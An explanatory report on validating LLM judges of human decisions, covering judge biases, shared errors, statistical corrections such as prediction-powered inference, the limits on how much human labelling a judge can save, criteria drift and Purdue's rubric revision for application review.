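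The well-known bias towards longer answers had nearly vanished in newer judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers containing lists and padded them with reworded copies of those lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time. Across the 21 newer judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between verdicts and differences in length was below 0.011. They used only one prompt and suppressed the built-in reasoning of models that have it, so an organisation's own judge could behave differently. They recommend a five-step protocol for checking a judge before use.

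### When more than one label is reasonable

These comparisons assume that each item has one right label. The foundation's field study may not have one, because its team was strong but a referee had pointed out a recruitment problem. A careful reviewer could defend either "sound" or "unsound".

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow more than one valid interpretation, so a rater may consider several labels reasonable. Most tests of judges use a forced choice, in which the rater must pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with a response set, in which the rater picks every label they consider reasonable.

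In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own and asked whether it was reasonable. People said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4's explanations may have swayed them, but in many of these cases the person probably saw both choices as defensible.

Forced choices can change which judge looks best. Suppose the foundation's reviewer gives a response set for each of 100 decisions and then has to pick one label for each. When both labels are reasonable, the reviewer usually gives the officer the benefit of the doubt. Two judges label the same decisions:

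| Labels the reviewer considers reasonable | Decisions | Reviewer's forced choice | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only "sound"** | 60 | 60 sound | 60 sound | 60 sound |
| **Only "unsound"** | 10 | 10 unsound | 7 unsound, 3 sound | 10 unsound |
| **Either** | 30 | 27 sound, 3 unsound | 30 sound | 10 sound, 20 unsound |

Suppose B's 20 "unsound" verdicts in the last row include the three decisions that the reviewer also called unsound. A then agrees with the forced choices on 60 + 7 + 27 = 94 decisions, and B on 60 + 10 + 13 = 83. A also has the higher kappa, 0.67 compared with 0.52. But A gave three verdicts that the reviewer considers unreasonable, all on clearly unsound decisions, and B gave none.

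B also flags 20 decisions that the reviewer could defend, so it isn't automatically the better choice. If a flag only leads to a conversation with the officer, the extra flags take some time, but if flags count against officers, B would be unfair to them. The foundation has to decide how it wants a judge to treat borderline decisions, and it can't settle that by measuring agreement with a single forced label.

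Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, which covered AI-written summaries and human-written sentences but no human decisions. They tested how well each judge decided which items to block and how well it estimated how common a property is. Judges they chose by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges they chose using response sets.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of agreement when judging whether summaries were fluent. But choosing it over Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 28 percentage points of error to the estimated share of fluent summaries.

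These results rely on simulated human response sets, because Guerdan and colleagues had only people's forced choices. They assumed that some of the people who picked one label would also have accepted the other, and varied that proportion over the range they had measured in the models. The simulation is good evidence that the problem can be serious, but the problem could be larger or smaller with people's real response sets.

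They first recommend writing instructions for handling borderline items, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where that isn't possible, they suggest asking raters for response sets. In their experiments, collecting both kinds of label for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

### High agreement and missed errors

Even when most items have a clear label, a judge can agree with people very often and still miss most of the errors it is meant to find. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether language models could check minimal pairs. Each pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one intended to be acceptable and the other not. Researchers use the pairs to test whether language models know grammar, usually after people have checked them.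 Because the pairs are test material, this evidence does not concern human decisions or AI output.

In the English set, about 20 people chose which sentence was better in each of 348 pairs. In 19 pairs, or 5.5%, no more than half chose the sentence the researchers intended. A checker should at least notice these pairs, though they aren't necessarily faulty, since dialects differ and acceptability is a matter of degree. A panel of three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, deciding by majority vote, flagged only 1.7% of all the pairs.

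| | Agreement with the human majority | Unsupported pairs found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One person** | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| **Five people, by majority** | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| **Three models, by majority** | 94.9% | 11% | 29% |

The models scored higher on agreement than five people, but they found less than a quarter as many of the unsupported pairs as one person did. Their agreement was high because they nearly always sided with the intended label, which is usually right. The person raised more false alarms, but an organisation looking for rare errors may well prefer false alarms to misses.

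The detection rates are imprecise because there were only 19 unsupported pairs, and the test Tang and Qu had planned in advance was inconclusive on whether the best model was worse than three people. The difference was smaller in a larger Quebec French set with 112 unsupported pairs, where the panel found 39% and one person found 50%. Asking the models to rate each sentence separately raised detection in English to between 38% and 52%, but it also produced many more false alarms.

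Tang and Qu also found that false alarms were more common on pairs that other language models got wrong. They gave the grammar test to ten smaller models and looked only at pairs that people supported. The models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs that the main model checker had flagged than on pairs that it had accepted. In a repeat of the test in Dutch, the difference was 13.4 points. Deleting the flagged pairs would therefore remove many questions that people get right and models get wrong. In the English and French sets, deleting them raised the models' scores by 5.6 points. The foundation could have a similar problem if officers drafted their decisions with one language model and another model judged them.

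In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong found a larger imbalance when 14 models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

### When several judges make the same mistake

An organisation with few human labels may run several models and trust the verdicts they agree on. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each label 80% of decisions correctly and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of decisions and wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is right more than 98% of the time.

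Now suppose something misleads all three judges on 10% of decisions, such as a confident note that hides a gap in the file, and their other errors are independent. Each judge is still right 80% of the time. But all three are right together on 63% of decisions and wrong together on 10%, so a unanimous verdict is right only 86% of the time. If the foundation sent only the split decisions to its reviewer, the reviewer would never see that 10%.

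Rao and Callison-Burch found a great deal of shared error among model judges. They compared three fairly cheap language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The material included chemistry answers and language learners' essays, both written by humans, as well as chatbot replies and dialogues. Seven of the nine datasets used mainly graded scales, and on all seven the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

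Human raters placed 36% of the essay scores in the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models placed more than 4.2% there. Someone who saw only the models' scores would be misled into thinking that hardly any of the essays were good, and adding another of these models would seem to confirm it. An organisation could correct a shared difference in severity like this one, but would need human labels to notice it.

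Rao and Callison-Burch then examined Jev's 84 most confident errors among the graded verdicts. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 cases, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, about 50% would have matched. More expensive models from the same three companies gave the same wrong answer 95% of the time. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 48%.

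Some of these apparent errors may be problems with the labels. Of the items that Jev got wrong with most confidence, 72 had been rated by several people, and those people had disagreed with each other on 62. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may also have followed conventions that the models' rubrics left out. If so, the models agreed with each other because they all lacked the same information, and a fourth model with the same rubric would lack it too.

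The judges' pooled verdict was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge in any of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models judged advertising in chatbot answers. Their majority vote matched the human label on 47.9% and 50.4% of items in two comparisons, while the best single judge matched it on 48.1% and 50.3%. Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers had trained on human preferences, did better than the vote in both comparisons, at 50.5% and 55.8%.

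### Holding people to the same standard

Defenders of model judges can reply that no instrument is ever fully validated, and that the foundation has never validated its senior reviewer. Nobody has checked whether long notes impress the reviewer, or whether reading the files in a different order would change the verdicts. If the foundation accepts the reviewer's verdicts without such checks, it seems unreasonable to require the checks before using a model.

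The same studies provide evidence for this reply. Tang and Qu randomly split the people who had judged each English pair into two halves. The halves' levels of support for the intended sentence had a rank correlation of only 0.54, though most pairs had strong support, which leaves little variation to correlate. On four of the six Rao and Callison-Burch sets with several human raters, Jev and the language models agreed with the human labels, on average, at least as well as one rater agreed with the others. On the essays they did much worse than the raters, scoring 0.18 against 0.50 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

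The reply is a convincing answer to anyone who would reject a model for faults that the reviewer shares, but it is weaker against errors that repeat across every file. One reviewer's odd preference affects only the files that reviewer reads, and a colleague with different preferences may notice it. If one model judges every file, its bias affects all of them, and a second model may well have the same bias.

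A model is also much easier to test than a person. The foundation can pad the notes in 100 old files, run the judge again the same afternoon for a few dollars, and count how many verdicts change. The reviewer would take weeks to reread the files and would remember many of them.

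## The case for using the model as an aid and correcting its errors with human labels

Suppose the foundation has made 5,000 grant decisions, and its board asks what share of them were sound. That is too many files for the reviewer to read. A language model can judge them all, but it may miss most of the unsound decisions. On this view, the board can use the model without trusting it. The model scores every decision, people label a random sample, and the foundation uses the differences between the scores and the labels in that sample to correct the model's total.

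Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, keeps the human labels in the calculation because the goal is to estimate the human verdict, and uses the judge's scores as cheap extra information about it. Kim contrasts this with the common practice of collecting human labels on whatever items are convenient, checking that the judge agrees with them often enough, and then relying on the judge alone. Kim writes about judges of AI output, but the method requires only a cheap score for every item and a human label for some of them.

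Survey statisticians have long used the same idea, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to predictions from any machine-learning system. *More power to you* (2023) presents a similar method for human-written texts from education trials, and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) does so for documents that experts have partly coded. None of the studies in this section tested the method on human decisions.

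### Correcting the total

Say the judge calls 80% of the 5,000 decisions sound. The foundation picks 250 at random for people to label, and in that sample people call 6 points fewer sound than the judge does. Counting "sound" as 1 and "unsound" as 0, the formula is:

corrected share = judge's average over all decisions − average of (judge − human) in the sample

The corrected share is 80% − 6%, or 74%.

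The judge helps when the sample that people label is unrepresentative. The human labels alone might also have given 74%. But if the sample happened to contain too many good decisions, people might call 77% of it sound and the judge 83%. The human labels alone would then give 77%, while the corrected share would still be 74%, because the judge's scores would be used to adjust for the sample being better than the whole.

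Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% margin of error as:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 250 + variance of the judge's labels / 5,000)

Suppose the judge and the people differ on 16% of decisions. Since the gap between them is 6 points, the judge must be too lenient on 11% and too strict on 5%. The variance of the differences is 0.16 − 0.06² = 0.156 and the variance of the judge's labels is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives a margin of 5.0 points. The 250 human labels alone would give a margin of 5.4 points, so adding 5,000 verdicts from this judge hardly helps. With a judge that differs from people on only 7% of decisions, the margin falls to 3.4 points. The foundation would need roughly 650 human labels to match that margin without a judge.

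A bad enough judge makes this estimate less precise than the human labels alone, which in this example happens when it differs from people on more than about 19% of decisions. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem with a weight, λ (lambda), that sets how much the judge counts:

corrected share = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all decisions − judge's average in the sample)

This is essentially the plain correction when λ is 1, and it doesn't use the judge's labels when λ is 0. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones, and the foundation can estimate it from the sample. For the judge that differs on 16% of decisions, the best value is about 0.58.

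| Judge and people differ on | Margin, plain correction | Margin, best λ | Human labels needed for the same margin as best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7% of decisions** | 3.4 points | 3.3 points | 680 |
| **16% of decisions** | 5.0 points | 4.6 points | 360 |
| **25% of decisions** | 6.3 points | 5.2 points | 270 |
| **No judge** | 5.4 points | 5.4 points | 250 |

### Why a known sampling rule protects the estimate

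Kim's version of the correction is called doubly robust. It first turns the judge's score into a prediction of the human label, and then calculates:

estimate = average over all decisions of [prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)]

R is 1 if a person labelled the decision and 0 if not, and π (pi) is the chance that the foundation picked it for human review. Here π is 250 / 5,000, or 0.05, so each difference in the sample is multiplied by 20. If the prediction is the judge's label, the result is the same 74% as before.

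Each decision has a 1 in 20 chance of being picked, and if it is, the difference between its human label and its prediction counts 20 times. Averaged over all the samples the foundation could have drawn, each decision therefore contributes its prediction plus that difference, which equals the human label. The prediction cancels out, however wrong it is, so a poor judge widens the margin of error but does not make the estimate systematically too high or too low.

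The name "doubly robust" comes from research on missing data, where researchers usually don't know why some values are missing. They then have to model either the missing values or the reasons they are missing, and a doubly robust estimate is valid if either model is right. Here the foundation decides which human labels will be missing, so it knows that its model of the reasons is right.

Some decisions can have a higher chance of being picked for labeling than others, as long as those chances are known. Suppose the foundation is more interested in the decisions that the judge flagged, so people label 100 of the 1,000 flagged decisions and 160 of the 4,000 others. They find that the judge was too strict on 25 of the flagged decisions and too lenient on 22 of the others. If the foundation simply averaged these differences, the judge would seem about 1 point too strict, and the estimated share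 of sound decisions would rise to 81%. But each flagged decision in the sample stands for 10 decisions, and each of the others stands for 25. The judge was therefore too strict on about 250 decisions and too lenient on about 550, which brings the estimate back to 74%.

If the reviewer chooses which files to read, perhaps because they are short or look interesting, nobody knows each file's chance of being selected, and the correction no longer protects against the model's errors.

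The method also assumes that nobody fitted the judge to the labels used for the correction. If the foundation rewrote its prompt until the judge matched the human labels on those 250 decisions, the judge's errors would shrink more there than on the other 4,750, and the correction would be too small. The foundation needs separate labels for developing the prompt, as Rubin and Grissom had in their study of aspiring principals.

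### How much human work a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the savings have a ceiling. For yes-or-no labels on a simple random sample, no unbiased correction can make each human label worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The judge that differs from people on 16% of decisions has a ρ² of 0.31. Even with a million verdicts from it, 250 human labels would be worth no more than about 360.

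They also proved that the judge can at most double the value of the human labels if it agrees with people no more often than a rule that passes everything would. That rule's agreement rate equals the share of items that people pass. So if people judge 90% of an organisation's decisions to be sound, the judge has to agree with them on more than 90% of decisions before it could more than double the value of their labels.

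High agreement alone doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any human labels. The judge in the foundation's first test of 100 decisions agreed with the reviewer on 88%, but its ρ² was only 0.04. Adding unlimited verdicts from that judge to 250 human labels would be like adding 10 human labels.

In experiments on AI output, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The experiments used exam questions and the chatbot comparisons from Zheng and colleagues, with models from 2024 or earlier.

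Savings on human work can also be modest. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) uses 5,294 student essays that people had scored for an education trial and ChatGPT then scored with the same rubric. The researchers estimated the effect of the teaching programme using the human scores for a random 30% of the essays. When they added ChatGPT's scores, the variance of the estimate was 2.91 times what it would have been with human scores for every essay. Without ChatGPT's scores, it would be expected to be about 3.33 times as large, so adding them reduced the variance about as much as having people score another 4% of the essays. Choosing the sample in a more targeted way reduced the variance further.

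Kim expresses the same ceiling as a minimum number of human labels. If a study would need 200 human labels without a judge and ρ² is 0.70, it still needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60, however many items the judge scores. With 2,000 judge scores, the study needs 65. But a ρ² of 0.70 is hard to reach with yes-or-no verdicts. Even the judge that differs from people on only 7% of decisions has a ρ² of 0.66.

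Kim argues that a judge can be useful even when agreement is modest, because any correlation saves some human work. An organisation has to weigh that saving against the work of building the judge. If the reviewer takes half an hour per file, the judge from the first test saves about five hours, while the one that differs on 16% of decisions saves about 50, which could easily be worth it.

### Passing or failing a limit

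Sometimes the board only needs a yes or no answer, such as whether fewer than a third of the decisions were unsound. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for such questions, originally designed to certify AI systems. The test depends on the judge's detection rate and its false alarm rate, which is the share of sound decisions it marks unsound.

The foundation estimates both rates from its 250 human labels. People called 65 of those decisions unsound and 185 sound. The judge that differs from them on 16% of decisions has a detection rate of 58% and a false alarm rate of 7%. If exactly a third of all decisions were unsound, it would flag:

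0.07 + (0.58 − 0.07) × 1/3 = 0.24

The foundation should therefore compare the judge's flags with 24%, not with 33%. The test then lowers that figure to allow for chance:

threshold = t − 1.645 × √[t(1 − t) / 5,000 + L² × D(1 − D) / 65 + (1 − L)² × F(1 − F) / 185]

Here t is the 24% just calculated, L is the board's limit of one third, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate. The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly passing to about 5%. The threshold is 19.7%, and the judge flagged 20% of the decisions, so the foundation fails.

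The foundation would have passed on the human labels alone, because people called 26% of the sample unsound and the threshold for a test without a judge is 28.4%. Adding the judge's 5,000 verdicts made the test less likely to pass an acceptable result, because the judge's error rates are uncertain. About 70% of the test's variance comes from the estimate of the judge's detection rate, which is based on only 65 unsound decisions, so having the judge score more files would barely help. Feng and colleagues work out when a judge improves the test. The judge that differs from people on 7% of decisions meets their condition, and the foundation would pass comfortably with it.

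They also found that prediction-powered inference usually recognises acceptable systems more often than their own test. In this example, even the plain correction would let the foundation pass. But their test shows which kind of mistake a judge makes, which an organisation may want to know before choosing a judge.

Error rates can also correct the total directly:

share unsound = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

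For the foundation, this gives (0.20 − 0.07) / (0.58 − 0.07), or about 26%, as before. If a judge flags unsound decisions only slightly more often than sound ones, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the measured rates produce large errors in the estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two corrections, the error-rate correction and tuned prediction-powered inference, on people's choices between chatbot answers (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*). GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 each judged three pairs of chatbots, with human labels for a random tenth of the comparisons. Without correction, the 90% interval for how often people preferred the first chatbot never contained the true figure in three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair. Both corrections fixed this, but the error-rate correction gave intervals that averaged 76 to 96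 percentage points wide, which makes them nearly useless. The intervals from tuned prediction-powered inference averaged 27 to 30 points.

Those judges don't seem to have saved any human work, though. The random tenth contained 41 to 49 human labels, and the standard formula gives an interval no more than 26 points wide from that many labels alone.

An organisation could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them, which makes the error-rate correction practical, but it can give wrong estimates where the judge's error rates differ. Suppose the foundation has a second office where 26% of decisions are unsound, as in the first, but the officers write longer notes and the judge detects only 30% of the unsound decisions. The judge flags 12.8% of that office's decisions. With the first office's error rates, the formula estimates that 12% are unsound, so the second office appears to make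 unsound decisions about half as often as the first.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's error rates can differ between the AI models it judges. Two models answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged whether the answers were correct. Its detection rate minus its false alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison that reused error rates, the corrected estimates ranked the wrong model as better with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each group before deciding to share them, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

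### Judges that accept too much

Ahmed, Sahai and Leong tested 14 models as judges of feedback to programming students. The models accepted nearly all the correct feedback but missed most of the incorrect feedback. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the same models to test two remedies. AI models wrote the feedback, and the aim was to estimate what share of each writer model's feedback was valid. People labelled the output of six of the writer models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid.

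The worst estimate by a single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. After the researchers recovered most of those verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

The researchers' first remedy is a minority veto, which marks feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This cut the largest error to 2.8 points and was much less affected by missing verdicts. They also relied on human labels to choose the threshold of four, which they picked because it worked best on the same six sets, so it may do less well on new ones.

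The veto overestimates the share of valid feedback by only 1 point, mainly because its mistakes cancel out. It catches only 30.9% of the invalid feedback and rejects 4.5% of the valid feedback. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, it wrongly accepts about 5.2% of all items and wrongly rejects about 4.2%. Nearly two thirds of its rejections are wrong. If 20% of the feedback were invalid and these rates stayed the same, the veto would overestimate the valid share by about 10 points.

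The second remedy is a regression that estimates every judge's error rates and every writing model's share of valid feedback together. For each pair of judge and writing model, it assumes that:

share accepted = valid share × acceptance rate for valid feedback + invalid share × acceptance rate for invalid feedback

With 14 judges and 14 writing models, there are 196 such equations and 42 unknowns. Many different solutions fit the equations almost equally well, including some in which the judges are far too generous, so the method uses human labels to determine the error rates. Without any human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. With one labelled set it did about as well as the veto, and with five the error fell to 1.2 points.

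Jain and colleagues describe that as a twofold improvement on the veto, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.2 points is an average of single errors, because using five of the six labelled sets leaves only one for testing. The veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six errors. Labelling five of the sets also took people about 200 hours. The regression relies on each judge having the same error rates for every writing model, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test. Jain and colleagues leave human-written work to future research.

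### From the total to a single decision

A corrected total doesn't correct any individual verdict. The foundation knows that about 74% of its 5,000 decisions were sound, but the judge that differs from people on 16% of them still marked about 550 unsound decisions as sound and 250 sound ones as unsound. The correction doesn't show which ones, so it doesn't help an officer whose sound decision was marked as unsound.

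The sample shows that people would agree with about 75% of this judge's flags and 86% of its passes. That may be good enough for choosing which files the reviewer should read next, but it would be unfair to discipline an officer on the basis of a single flag when about one in four is wrong.

Comparing officers is difficult for the same reason. If 20 officers made 250 decisions each, each officer would have only 12 or 13 of the 250 human labels, and the plain correction would leave a margin of more than 20 points. The foundation could get a smaller margin by applying the overall correction of 6 points to everyone, but it would be assuming that the judge makes the same mistakes about every officer, including those who write long notes.

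The correction also moves the total towards the human labels, whether or not they are right. If the reviewer marks grants down for bad luck, the 74% includes that bias, and a model without it would look too lenient. Kim treats the human ratings as a gold standard and acknowledges that the method doesn't deal with unreliable raters. Someone who thinks the model judges better than the reviewer would therefore have no reason to accept the correction.

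## The case that evaluators form their standards while judging

Correcting a model with human labels only makes sense if all the labels follow the same standard. Suppose the foundation's reviewer starts with the rule that an officer must answer every serious objection from a referee. After 40 files, the reviewer notices that referees object to something in almost every project, and that officers sensibly ignore much of it. From then on, the reviewer counts an objection as "serious" only if it could have made the project fail, and marks down only decisions that leave such an objection unanswered, even though the rubric's wording hasn't changed.

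On this view, people need criteria to judge but discover them as they go, so a reviewer whose standards change along the way has done nothing wrong. A rubric written before anyone has read the files is only a first guess at the reviewer's standard, and a language model that follows it closely may apply rules the reviewer has since abandoned.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, first described this problem for model judges and named it criteria drift. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's output:

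1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks, which are either short programs or prompts for a model judge.
3. While the checks run, the developer marks some of the outputs good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best fits those marks, balancing the detection rate against false alarms.

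Nine people who build products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 had picked out and described up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. Another was unsure whether "Nike" should count when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

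The study is small, concerns AI output and doesn't report how many marks people changed. Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have let the criteria settle, because participants were adapting to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep coming. They compare this to courts, whose standards are never fully settled. They also cite earlier research on teachers, who often update their grading rubrics to reflect common errors.

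A less flattering explanation of the proper-noun example is that the participants lowered their standards to suit the model. A reviewer who reads dozens of grant files with no reply to the referee may similarly come to see the omission as normal. Evaluators whose criteria drift may be learning or lowering their standards, and they may not be able to tell which.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) also found that criteria drift. They asked experts, lay users and five language models to write criteria for AI answers about nutrition and maths teaching, before and after seeing the answers. Afterwards, all three groups wrote criteria based on features of the answers. Experts also wrote criteria in response to errors, and lay users in response to gaps, but the models did neither. An organisation that asks a model to derive a rubric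 from sample files may therefore get one that allows the files' faults.

Evaluators don't always change their criteria much. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), teaching experts compared a chatbot's answers with a model judge's scores and often disagreed with the judge. They clarified some wording and adjusted the scales, but made no major changes. The researchers say the edits stayed small because the experts couldn't rerun the judge to see what an edit did.

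### How far labels move

If criteria drift matters, people should label the same item differently after they have judged many others. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 people who looked for manipulation and other social influence in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again.

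The ten experts changed the most. The average number of possible consequences they listed per dialogue rose from 2.3 to 3.3, while the other 15 people's average barely moved. Yet agreement on which techniques a dialogue contained rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, so the experience didn't bring the annotators much closer to a common standard. A question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues may have caused some of the changes.

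Some changed labels are just inconsistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled passages from research papers, partly on whether they found them annoying, and saw 80 of the passages twice without warning. One gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80, and the other to 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10% in another, labelled on a different day. The passages came in random order, so this rise looks more like a change in standard.

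The foundation could slip 50 early files back into the reviewer's pile. If 12 labels change, six in each direction, the reviewer is probably just inconsistent. If 11 of the 12 change from "unsound" to "sound", the reviewer has almost certainly become more lenient, because a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Early labels and frozen rubrics

Suppose the foundation tests a judge on 100 labels, and the reviewer gave 40 of them before relaxing the rule about objections. The reviewer marked eight of those 40 decisions unsound but would now mark only four of them unsound. The reviewer marked six of the 60 later decisions unsound.

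A judge that applies the reviewer's current standard perfectly will flag 4 + 6 = 10 decisions, but 14 are labelled unsound. Its raw agreement is 96%, and its detection rate appears to be 10/14, or 71%. If the foundation adjusts the prompt to catch the other four, the judge will get worse. Kim's method of correcting the total would have the same problem, because it would move the estimate towards 14% unsound, although the reviewer would now call 10% unsound.

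The obvious remedy is to relabel the early files, though some changes to a rubric don't require this. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), which labelled research papers, changed its scheme halfway through, but only where the existing labels could be converted, usually by merging several narrow ones into a broader one. The foundation can't convert a bare "unsound" this way, because the label doesn't record which objection the reviewer had. It could if the reviewer had written down a reason for each verdict.

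There is still a good argument for freezing a rubric, because officers in the same review deserve the same standard. If the rubric changes after file 40, the reviewer judges the first 40 officers by a different standard from the rest. The foundation could let the reviewer revise the criteria during a first batch, relabel that batch, and then freeze the rubric for the rest of the round. It would still have to expect new kinds of file once the judge is in use.

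### The Purdue application review

Staff at Purdue University in Indiana revised a rubric while building a judge, and then used the judge on real applicants. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how the university handled about 3,000 applications for its 2026 summer research programme. Eligibility rules, such as a minimum grade average, cut these to about 1,200. GPT-5.2 then scored each remaining applicant's statement of purpose, a personal essay of 500 to 2,000 words that informs a human decision on the application.

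The rubric had six criteria: motivation for research, initiative, understanding of the programme, fit with future plans, reflection on challenges, and problem solving. Each was worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 18. The model had to give reasons for and against each score and support them with quotations from the statement.

Scoring took 4.6 hours and cost $25. In earlier years, a team of human graders did this work, which took weeks to organise. This time, a single coordinator spent about four hours going through the results in order of total score and flagging strong candidates. Aggarwal and colleagues stress that the model didn't shortlist anyone and that final selection also used other criteria.

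Four hours for 1,200 applicants is 12 seconds each, so the coordinator can't have read most of the statements in full. The quotations made checking faster because the coordinator could confirm that the evidence for a score was there. But quotations are much more useful for catching points an applicant didn't earn than points the model missed. If the model overlooked an applicant's best paragraph, that applicant would appear far down the list, and the coordinator would have no sign of what was missing.

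The programme's earlier rubric, written for human reviewers, used phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm" and "exceptional problem-solving abilities". The team found that the model scored much better when observable behaviour separated one level from the next, so they rewrote the levels. They also say the new wording made scores easier for the coordinator to verify. They give no figures for either improvement.

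To calibrate the model, the coordinator scored about nine statements, roughly three each of high, medium and low quality. The team gave these to the model as examples, then adjusted the prompt and reran the examples until the model's scores matched the coordinator's. A match on examples the model had already seen is very weak evidence of how well it scored the other 1,200 statements. Even if it had correctly scored nine statements it had never seen, its true error rate could still have been as high as 28%. The team compared the model with people only informally. They list the lack of a formal agreement study as a limitation and plan to do one next.

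Adjusting a prompt by looking at a few results is unreliable. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people revised prompts for a data-labelling task without correct labels to check against. After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine people, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. Accuracy improved for three of the ten people who looked at only ten items per round. Purdue's team did have the coordinator's scores to aim for, but only a few.

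### What the new wording rewards

The criterion for initiative shows what changed at Purdue:

| Score | Earlier rubric | 2026 rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Does nothing beyond required courses, and may pass up clear opportunities | Pursues science only through courses |
| **1** | Takes easy opportunities but makes little effort to find better ones | Has done at least one thing outside required courses |
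| **2** | Is proactive within the limits of their college, for example in a campus lab | Looks for more, by networking or through competitive applications |
| **3** | Is resourceful and determined, with several research experiences, an outside programme or, at a small college, a self-driven project | Looks for opportunities outside their own institution |

Suppose a student at a small college with no research labs has spent two years building a water sensor with a professor. The earlier rubric specifically allows for this situation, and the student would probably get a 3. Under the new rubric, the project counts as one activity outside required courses, which earns a 1 unless the student also networked or competed for a place. Another student, at a large university, has ignored the labs on campus but applied to several summer programmes elsewhere. That student gets a 3 under the new rubric,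 but a reader using the earlier one might have seen little initiative and given a 1.

The new wording therefore rewards applicants for looking beyond their own institution, and no longer for making the most of limited surroundings. Two points out of 18 could move an applicant far down the list, which the coordinator reads in order of score.

### A clearer standard or a different one

The Purdue revision can be read as making a vague standard checkable. Two graders can easily disagree about whether enthusiasm is contagious, and an applicant can't challenge a score based on that judgment. The motivation criterion fits this reading fairly well. An applicant now gets 1 point for mentioning either what sparked their interest in science or why they continue with it, and 2 for mentioning both, which is close to what the earlier rubric was meant to reward.

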